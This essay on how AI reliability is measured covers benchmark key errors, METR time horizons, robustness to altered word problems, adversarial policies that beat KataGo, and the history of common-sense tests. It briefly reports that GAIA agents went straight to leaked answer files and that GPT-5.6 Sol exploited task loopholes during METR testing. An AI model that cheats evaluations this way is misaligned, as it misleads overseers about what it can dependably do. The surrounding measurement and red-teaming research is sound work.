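Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Some tasks had a wrong answer in the key, and others had ambiguous instructions. An agent can do such a task properly and still be marked as failing on every run.

Wrong answer keys matter most when systems are nearly perfect. If 3 tasks in 100 have a wrong key, a system that never makes a mistake will score 97%, and its pass^k will be 97% for any k. Someone who didn't know about the wrong keys and assumed the failures were random would predict a pass^8 of 78% and conclude that the system was unreliable.

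In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues ran the leading models of the time on 15 well-known benchmarks. They inspected by hand the questions that any model got wrong, then corrected or removed those with a wrong answer key or unclear wording. Many apparent failures were due to errors in the benchmarks, but the models also made real mistakes on the cleaned questions, including elementary-school word problems. For example, when asked which of two events in a passage happened second, some models tended to name the one that happened first. The method can't catch a wrong answer key that every model agrees with, because no model's answer would be marked wrong.

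Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the full τ-bench and a cleaned version. On the cleaned version, accuracy was higher for all the agents, and calibration improved more than any other reliability measure. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a good agent that is marked wrong on a faulty task five times out of five still counts as consistent.

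Faults in a test can also inflate an agent's score. The Princeton team found that its GAIA agents had access to a folder containing a file with the correct answer. The names of other folders revealed which benchmark the agents were taking, and copies of the answers were on the web, where some agents went straight to them. The team fixed these leaks. It also found that agents had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because its harness was missing a piece of software. Someone reading only the scores would have mistaken this for a weakness of the models.

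### How errors build up over a long task

Repeating a task can expose unreliability, and so can making it longer. An unattended agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps, according to the formula p^n, where p is the success rate per step and n is the number of steps. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that models which write one word after another are doomed, because their chance of staying on track shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer.

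The same formula can support optimism. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising the chance per step to 99.9% extends that length to 693 steps. This tenfold increase comes from an improvement that would hardly be visible on a test of single steps.

Both arguments assume that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that any error ruins the task. Neither assumption holds for programmers, or for agents that can run their code and read the error message. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. But an agent can't repair mistakes it doesn't notice. If it has misread the instructions, it may check its work at every step and find nothing wrong.

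An error can also make later errors more likely. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn the model had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on a single turn became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more it made afterwards, and this happened with larger models too. Those models were therefore less likely to get every turn right than p^n suggests.

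But models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one turn. Errors do compound in a model that treats its own past output as a pattern to continue, but LeCun's argument requires this to be unavoidable in language models, and it doesn't seem to be.

### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time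 horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, so the horizon doesn't cover everything a person does in two hours at the office. METR compares the tasks to work that one could give to a new hire who knows nothing about the project.

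Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
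| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person just over two working days, but it reaches 80% success, still a weak standard of dependability, only on tasks of up to about three hours. METR gives no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would make the result unreliable.

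The exact lengths are uncertain. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of those. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to more than 60. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The growth rate varied much less. Horizons double about every four months, and none of the variations in the reanalysis changed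 the doubling time by more than 10%.

Cheating has become a bigger problem than timing. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited loopholes in the tasks so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of these figures. It is hard to say which one a definition of AGI should use, because a model that cheats may well be able to do the task without cheating, but users can't depend on it to do so.

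In November 2026 METR published an updated assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

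### Does an agent have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results: an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success would then fall exponentially with the length of the task, like radioactive decay. If it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Statisticians call the risk per minute a hazard rate, so this is a constant-hazard model.

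Under the model, one measured horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. Ord found that the model fitted the data then available fairly well, though he presented it as a hypothesis. He also noticed that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard would imply, possibly because people are better at recovering from their mistakes.

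The newer figures fit Ord's constant-hazard model less well. It predicts that an AI model's 50% horizon will be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but in the table above the ratio is between 4 and 10. The confidence intervals are wide enough that most of these AI models, considered individually, could still be consistent with the prediction. But all six ratios are higher than predicted, which means that success falls off more gradually with task length than Ord's model predicts.

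Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the shape of the decline by dropping METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Without that assumption, difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, a model with a half-life of five hours should fail about 0.5% of 2-minute tasks and 7% of 30-minute tasks, a difference that should be easy to see.

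A likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in what they require. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded on all six runs for fewer than 2% of the tasks. Its failures near its horizon therefore depended mostly on the task rather than on chance, and the time a task took people didn't indicate whether GPT-5 could do it.

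Under a constant hazard, a user whose agent has failed should try again. With GPT-5, trying again would have been pointless on a third of the tasks and unnecessary on another third. A user who learned which tasks fell into each group could have relied on it completely for some two-hour jobs, but Ethan Mollick has pointed out that it often takes an expert to work out what a jagged system can do.

### Agents at work

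METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and some AI companies now publish figures on how well their agents perform in the companies' own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with estimates of how the same models would do on METR's test. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of early September, Naam gives an estimate of 26.7 hours and says this is 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

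The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a broader index of benchmark scores, and the longest 80% horizon in METR's own data is 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. People at work also ask for things that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, 3.1 hours is about 15 times 12 minutes, so a fairly large gap remains.

OpenAI's figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. If that is comparable with the 12-minute figure, it is further evidence against a constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete at most 11% of two-hour tasks. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. The agents succeeded on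 79% of checks on training runs, but only 25% of the time at complex coding for inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model.

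## Measuring whether success survives changed conditions

OpenAI's agents succeeded about three times as often at one kind of research work as at another, so a success rate on one set of tasks may poorly predict the rate on another. Switching to a different kind of work is a large change, but researchers who study robustness often start with changes that shouldn't matter, such as changing the name of the person in a word problem.

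### Names, numbers and small kiwis

The best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), began with GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. The problems are public, so a model may have learned the answers in training. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the new versions. Accuracy was generally lower than on the original problems, and it varied more when the numbers changed than when only the names did.

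They also added clauses that look relevant but aren't, as in this problem:

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| Altered | The same, except that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average" | 190 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. All the models did worse on questions like this, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by more than 65%. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause usually didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were copying steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning.

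The evidence about names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They treated the 50 versions of a problem as related, because a model that can't solve one version will probably fail the others too. They also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in 4 of those 8 models.

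All the models answered the same questions, so if those questions happened to be slightly harder, all the scores would have fallen together. A drop in nearly every model could therefore still be due to chance. The reanalysis doesn't cover the irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't challenge the kiwi result, and it covers only fairly small models from 2024 or earlier.

For newer models, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, rewrote the whole story of a problem while keeping its numbers and its answer. A question about a spreading plague might become one about a rumour. They tested 14 models, including o3 and GPT-5.1, and combined their rewrites with older kinds of alteration:

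| Change to the GSM8K problems | Average loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Different wording | 1.2 |
| Different names and numbers | 2.4 |
| Different story | 4.0 |
| A mixture including irrelevant sentences and changed arithmetic | 5.4 |
| Different names and numbers, then a different story | 8.3 |
| The mixture, then a different story | 13.5 |

Changing names and numbers now lowers these models' scores only slightly, but making several changes at once still lowers them substantially. A newer model isn't necessarily more robust. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 lost 18.4 points on the hardest combination of changes, while its predecessor, GPT-5, lost 9.1.

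Some of the loss may come from flaws in the questions. In one example from Singh and colleagues, a shopper takes $1,100 to a store, buys 4 packs of crackers at 25 cents each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left, so she must have bought 1,088 pretzels. In a version that is harder for models, the shopper "spent $1100" on the equivalent goods and ended up with 1% of her money. Read literally, this means that she bought 1,099 of the more expensive item, but the method keeps 1,088, the original answer, so a model that reads the question carefully could be marked wrong.

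A gap between scores on original and altered questions also doesn't show which score is misleading. Singh and colleagues found no drop in scores when they altered questions from a benchmark released in November 2025, which the models had probably not seen. This suggests that part of the gap on GSM8K comes from memorised answers, which inflate the score on the original questions. If so, the scores on the altered questions better reflect what the models can do, and those scores aren't that bad.

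Other tests give mixed results. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored about 90 to 97 on logic puzzles with irrelevant premises or added negations, close to its 94 on the original puzzles, while the smaller GPT-5-mini scored only 64 to 79. Typing errors have a larger effect. On 100 items in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), they lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points in its "thinking" mode, more than in its standard mode. Misleading remarks in a conversation can lower scores even more. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), they reduced Claude Opus 5's score from 82% to 39% in one condition, but only from 96% to 90% in another.

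### Unfamiliar cases

Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in, can be much larger than an extra clause in a school word problem about kiwis. Suppose a system fails every case of one rare kind and gets everything else right. If that kind makes up 1 in 1,000 test cases, the system scores 99.9%. If the system is then used where that kind makes up 1 in 5 cases, its accuracy falls to about 80%, although the system hasn't changed. The original score was accurate, but it was an average, so rare cases had very little effect on it and cases missing from the test had none.

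Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes from this sort of dependence that "A is AGI" has no definite meaning unless one also states a family of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Given these, Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning, robustness and calibration. The breadth condition requires that the system have at least a 1 − δ chance of reaching a required score on a randomly drawn task, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

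Whether a system meets the standard depends on which tasks come up. Unless it does equally well at everything, it does some task well and another badly, so it would pass if only the first came up and fail if only the second did. But nobody would call a system general because it could do one task. Reasonable people might still agree on a wide range of tasks, and a system might pass on every range they would accept.

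Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile, in that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can destroy it. The proof replaces a share η of the old mix with a task the system fails, which breaks the breadth condition if η is greater than δ, the tolerated failure rate. The change therefore can't be arbitrarily small. By the same mathematics, if a system fails 1% of tasks and the definition tolerates 5%, the system will still meet the condition after any change that shifts less than 4% of the probability from some tasks to others.

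The theorem that universal robustness is impossible has a similar problem. Its proof counts any harm from a change, however rare, as a violation, which is correct only if the tolerated rate is zero. Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, which limits what computers can decide about programs, to argue that no procedure can certify AGI. But Rice's theorem concerns programs without limits on their running time. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, one could in principle check a deterministic system by running it on all of them.

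It is still useful to demand that people who claim AGI state the tasks and the resources. The Levels of AGI scale, for example, doesn't specify what counts as "most" tasks. But this doesn't make forecasts of AGI the "category errors" Majumdar claims they are, since a forecaster can name a range of tasks and then be right or wrong about it.

Majumdar also proves that a system's worst average score over every possible mix of tasks equals its score on its worst task, because someone who can choose the mix can choose that task every time. An opponent did almost exactly this in the game of Go.

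### How a bad player beat the best Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human professional. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

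Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker played against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses. The attacker had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's internal settings.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple rule against passing early, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

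The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Without search, the repaired KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 search visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7% of games. Even the original version with 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, lost 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

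The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied its games and learned to use the ring himself, without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

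KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A flaw like this can go unnoticed in ordinary play because it affects results only when the positions that trigger it come up. If they come up once in 100,000 games, the flaw barely affects KataGo's record, but an opponent who can steer the game towards them will reach them in nearly every game. KataGo could therefore have a near-perfect record against ordinary opponents and still lose almost every game to this one.

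### Three attempts at a defence

Once people knew about the ring, they tried to fix it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each of them. The win rates below are all for defended programs using 65,536 visits:

| Defence | Result against the original ring attack | Win rate of a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
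| KataGo's developer adds positions from known attacks to its training | Never loses | 56% |
| An attacker and KataGo take turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds | Rarely loses | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer, replaces KataGo's | Loses 2.5% of games at 512 visits | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they were designed for. Teaching KataGo to beat a particular attacker took little computing power, and in the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. But the defenders did badly against new versions of the ring that look almost the same to people. KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from its type of network, which might evaluate groups of stones too locally. A transformer, which is a different type of network, had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues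 now suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does.

A comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* distinguishes two possibilities. KataGo might nearly have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or there might always be another exploit no matter how many are fixed. The results so far don't clearly support either. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which suggests a single bug that is hard to fix. But Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't make the recapture it needs because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search.

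### Does a failure like this count against intelligence?

People have blind spots too. Magicians exploit them, and Tseng and colleagues cite research showing that subtle changes to images can influence human as well as machine perception. KataGo was also at an unfair disadvantage, because its opponent had practised against a frozen copy of it and could check how it would respond to any position. No human player has ever had to face such an opponent. If someone could do this to a professional, they might well find a ridiculous way to beat them. So a flaw that only a determined search can find isn't a good reason to deny that a system is intelligent.

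The response to the discovery is better evidence. A novice can learn to defend against the ring from a few minutes' explanation, even when its shape varies slightly. KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to variations. People can't unlearn the arrowhead illusion either, but they can use a ruler. More search similarly helps KataGo by making the attacks less successful, but it doesn't stop them. This seems to me the strongest reason to count the failure against KataGo's understanding of Go.

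What the Go results imply for general systems is less clear. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be easy to achieve there, as the programs are extremely strong and an attacker can only make legal moves. They argue that if robustness is hard in Go, it will be harder in open-ended work. But a language model learns from the writing of many people, so it may be less prone to the blind spots of a program that has only played itself.

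### Tests that depend on who is searching

Some proposed tests of AGI also rely on a person searching for failures. In Turing's imitation game, the judge can ask anything, and a good judge will look for questions that expose the machine. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. But the conversations lasted five minutes, and the judges were students and paid online volunteers, not experts in exposing machines.

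A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a much harder version of the Turing test, which Kurzweil bet a machine would pass by 2029. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine must, among other things, convince at least two of the judges that it is human. In two hours, a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new, or try ten variations of the kiwi problem. A result from five-minute chats is therefore weak evidence of whether a machine would pass this version.

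Even in a long Turing test, a judge can identify the machine by its strengths as well as its weaknesses. For example, the judge could ask for the product of two nine-digit numbers, and a correct answer would give the machine away. Hassabis proposes instead that experts should need months to find a flaw in an AGI, which avoids this problem because being too good at arithmetic isn't a flaw.

Both tests depend on the size of the search. Someone asking random questions needs tens of thousands of them to be fairly sure of finding an error that occurs once in 10,000. A skilled searcher needs fewer, because they use each answer to decide where to look next.

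The Go experiments show the same dependence. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, played the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of training. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so a tester who stopped there might have concluded that deeper search made the program safe. The attacker from the ninth round, trained with 26% of the defender's compute, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Singh and colleagues' word problems show something similar on a smaller scale. When they kept only the altered questions that a separate group of older models didn't all solve, the average loss reached about 28% of the original accuracy.

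Repairs are easy to misread for the same reason. After someone fixes a flaw, the program can beat the old attack a thousand times in a row, as KataGo did after the rule against early passing. Those games are excellent evidence about the old attack but almost no evidence about the ring weakness, which was there the whole time. To learn whether other flaws remain, researchers have to run a new search against the repaired system, and a failed search shows only that flaws are hard to find with that much effort.

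Anyone reporting that a system survived months of expert testing would therefore need to state how many experts there were, what access and tools they had, and how much computing power they used. Experts who can train an automated attacker will test far more cases in a month than experts who type questions by hand, so a system could pass Hassabis's test one year and fail it the next without having changed.

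## What common sense is and how it has been tested

Experts with months to find a weakness in a supposed AGI would probably try everyday situations early on, because AI systems have had trouble with those since the field began. To attribute a failure to a lack of common sense, the experts would need some idea of what common sense is. Researchers have worked on that question since the 1950s. They have also repeatedly devised tests of common sense, many of which AI systems have since passed.

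### McCarthy's advice taker

In November 1958 John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" a few years earlier, proposed a program called the advice taker at a symposium in Teddington, England. His talk was published as *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959). Ordinary programs only followed instructions, but the advice taker would also accept facts. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky called these two kinds of input "declarative, as well as imperative, sentences." The program would then work out for itself what to do.

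McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that the man's car is at home, that the airport is in the same county, and that people can walk around at home and, if they have a car, drive around the county. From this it should deduce that the man can walk to his car and then drive to the airport.

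The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He objected that the conclusion didn't follow, since a taxi might be cheaper, or the man could cancel his flight. He was right that the reasoning isn't strict deduction. "Walk to the car" is a sensible conclusion from those facts, but one more fact, such as a flat battery, could make it a bad one.

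McCarthy's definition of common sense has two parts, knowledge and reasoning. Someone who knows that glass breaks when it hits a hard floor can reason that a wine glass should come off a low table before a toddler wakes up. A system might be able to state that glass breaks but fail to draw that conclusion. Doug Lenat, who spent decades building a database of everyday facts called Cyc, told Communications of the ACM that common sense involves tens of millions of rules of thumb that people almost never state. But he also said that anyone who can't reason logically doesn't have common sense.

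The boundary between knowledge and reasoning isn't sharp. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who has long worked on common sense, describes the two as a continuum. A parent who has moved a hundred glasses away from toddlers no longer has to infer anything. The boundary is even harder to find in language models, because someone has probably written down many of the conclusions that a model might otherwise have to infer.

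### Conclusions that new facts overturn

For decades, the main way to give machines common sense was to write everyday knowledge as statements in logic and let a program draw inferences from them. In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (2017) traces this approach back to the beginning of AI research. It soon ran into the difficulty that Bar-Hillel had noticed. Adding a fact never removes a conclusion in ordinary logic, but it can in everyday reasoning.

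*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) uses birds to illustrate default reasoning. A program told that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety can fly. If it is then told that Tweety is a penguin, it should withdraw that conclusion but keep the fact that Tweety is a bird. The rule "all birds fly" would produce a contradiction, and a rule listing every exception would never be finished. So the programmer makes "can fly" a default for birds, which robins inherit, and cancels it for penguins.

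People constantly draw conclusions that they would drop if they learned of an exception, which researchers call default reasoning. Someone who hears that the only key to a shed is locked inside it will conclude that they can't get in without breaking something. They drop that conclusion when they hear that a window is open at the back. Without defaults, a system couldn't conclude anything until it had ruled out every possible exception. It also has to be able to cancel a default when it learns of an exception, such as the open window.

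### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. When something happens, most facts about the world stay the same, but a program that reasons in logic cannot infer this unless someone states it explicitly.

In McCarthy's traveller example, a program has the facts that a man is at his desk and his car is in the garage before he gets up. It also has a rule that a person who walks from one place to another is then at the second place. The program applies the rule and infers that the man is in the garage after walking there. But the rule covers only where the man is, so the program can't infer that the car is still in the garage, and therefore can't infer that he can drive it.

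One could add a statement that walking doesn't move cars, but one would then also need statements that walking doesn't empty the fuel tank, change the colour of the car or move the airport. With 50 kinds of action and 100 kinds of fact, there could be up to 5,000 such statements, nearly all of them about facts that an action doesn't change.

A much shorter solution is a default rule that facts stay true unless an action is known to change them. Another is to list everything that can change each kind of fact, which requires only 100 statements. For example, a car stays put unless someone drives, tows or pushes it. This works if the list is complete. According to Davis and Marcus, researchers largely understand how to reason about actions under certain restrictions. For example, one thing happens at a time, every change results from an event, and the program knows everything relevant about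 the starting situation. A real traveller lacks such complete knowledge, because he doesn't know whether somebody has stolen his car.

### What everyday knowledge is about

Davis and Marcus list time, space, physical objects and other minds among the basic subjects that people reason about without being able to explain how.

Time is the easiest of these for a machine. Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, so he must also have died first. A program can work this out by solving a few inequalities, and Davis and Marcus regarded such problems as largely solved. Extracting the facts about time from ordinary text was much harder, because readers often have to infer the order of events.

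Reasoning about space and physical objects is harder. A basketball rolls smoothly in any direction, but an American football does so only when its long axis is horizontal, and a program has to consider all three dimensions at once to explain the difference. If someone sticks a pin into a carrot, the hole is in the carrot and not in the pin. It isn't clear how general the rule for such cases should be. It should probably cover nails in wood, but a finger pushed through a knitted mitten makes no new hole, and a pin in water makes one that fills immediately.

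Davis and Marcus illustrate reasoning about other minds with the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer wakes up with his horse's severed head in his bed. To understand it, a viewer has to see that the man who arranged it wanted to show the producer that he could have him killed, and expected the producer to recognise that purpose. Hardly any viewers find this difficult. In 2015 Davis and Marcus thought that such inferences were far beyond any AI system. Language models can now explain the scene, but it is famous and many people have explained it online.

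The long tail, as Davis and Marcus call it, is a more lasting obstacle. For example, a robot waiter shouldn't pour wine into a glass containing a dead cockroach. This situation is rare and hardly any text mentions it, but there are so many equally rare situations that one or another comes up all the time. A system can therefore do well quickly by learning the common cases, but then improve very slowly. The long tail also makes common sense hard to test, because any list of questions covers only a tiny part of it.

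### A test made of pairs of sentences

In his 1972 doctoral thesis, Terry Winograd gave the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be using what they know about councils, demonstrators and permits.

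In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, which he called Winograd schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers the test's history. In the best-known schema, one version is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the other replaces "large" with "small". The examiner picks one version at random and asks what is too large, or too small.

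The pairs were supposed to make shortcuts useless. For example, a program that guesses that a pronoun refers to the nearest noun would be right for one version of each schema and wrong for the other, so it would score 50%, the same as by tossing a coin. Any clue present in both versions fails for the same reason. Levesque also banned schemas in which the changed word gives the answer away. He rejected one in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast. A program could choose "racecar" just because that word and "fast" often occur together in text.

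People solve about 95% of the schemas correctly. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a set of 60 similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 a program reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. The successful programs were language models trained first on a large amount of text and then on similar problems. Such a model can solve a schema by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choosing the more probable sentence.

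Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom created or promoted the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded that solving the schemas doesn't show an ability to reason with common sense, partly because the schemas weren't as good as they had thought. Simple associations between words were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more than about repairing trees. The schemas had also been online for years, so the models' training data could have included some of them.

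Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that models did much worse under stricter conditions. One of these gave credit for a schema only if the model got both versions right. A program that always answers "the trophy" gets half of the sentences right but earns no credit under this rule. A model that gets 90% of single sentences right may get both right in as few as 80% of pairs.

Douglas Hofstadter had predicted much of this. In February 2011 he wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract clever engineers, who would find techniques for this one kind of sentence without improving understanding in general. When Levesque's colleagues came to doubt their test after machines had passed it, they were being consistent with their reason for designing it. They had chosen pronouns because they believed that a program would need to know many other things to resolve them, and the first programs to do so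 plainly lacked that knowledge.

### Datasets that filter out the easy questions

Davis wrote most of the original schemas himself, at about three an hour, and nobody has found a way to produce good ones in bulk. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried with WinoGrande, released in 2019. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems. To remove the easy ones, they used a language model to turn each problem into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. If the classifiers got a problem right too often, it presumably contained a giveaway, and the researchers removed it. People scored 94% on the problems, and the best models at first scored 79%.

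In HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues released the same year, the task is to choose which of four endings best continues a short passage, such as a description of someone trying to bathe a reluctant dog. One ending is real, and a language model wrote the others. The team used a second model to detect the machine-written endings, replaced the ones it detected, and repeated this until the second model did badly. People then checked that the right answer was still clear to them. Humans scored over 95% on the test, compared with about 47% for the best model of the time. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023.

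Filtering out the questions that programs find easy raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, because those are very hard for any program. Suppose 500 of 10,000 questions have a wrong answer, and the filter removes 70% of the good questions but none of the bad ones. That leaves 2,850 good questions and 500 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 15%. Human checks can catch some of these, but Kocijan and colleagues found that WinoGrande's schemas were often flawed and didn't come close to meeting Levesque's conditions.

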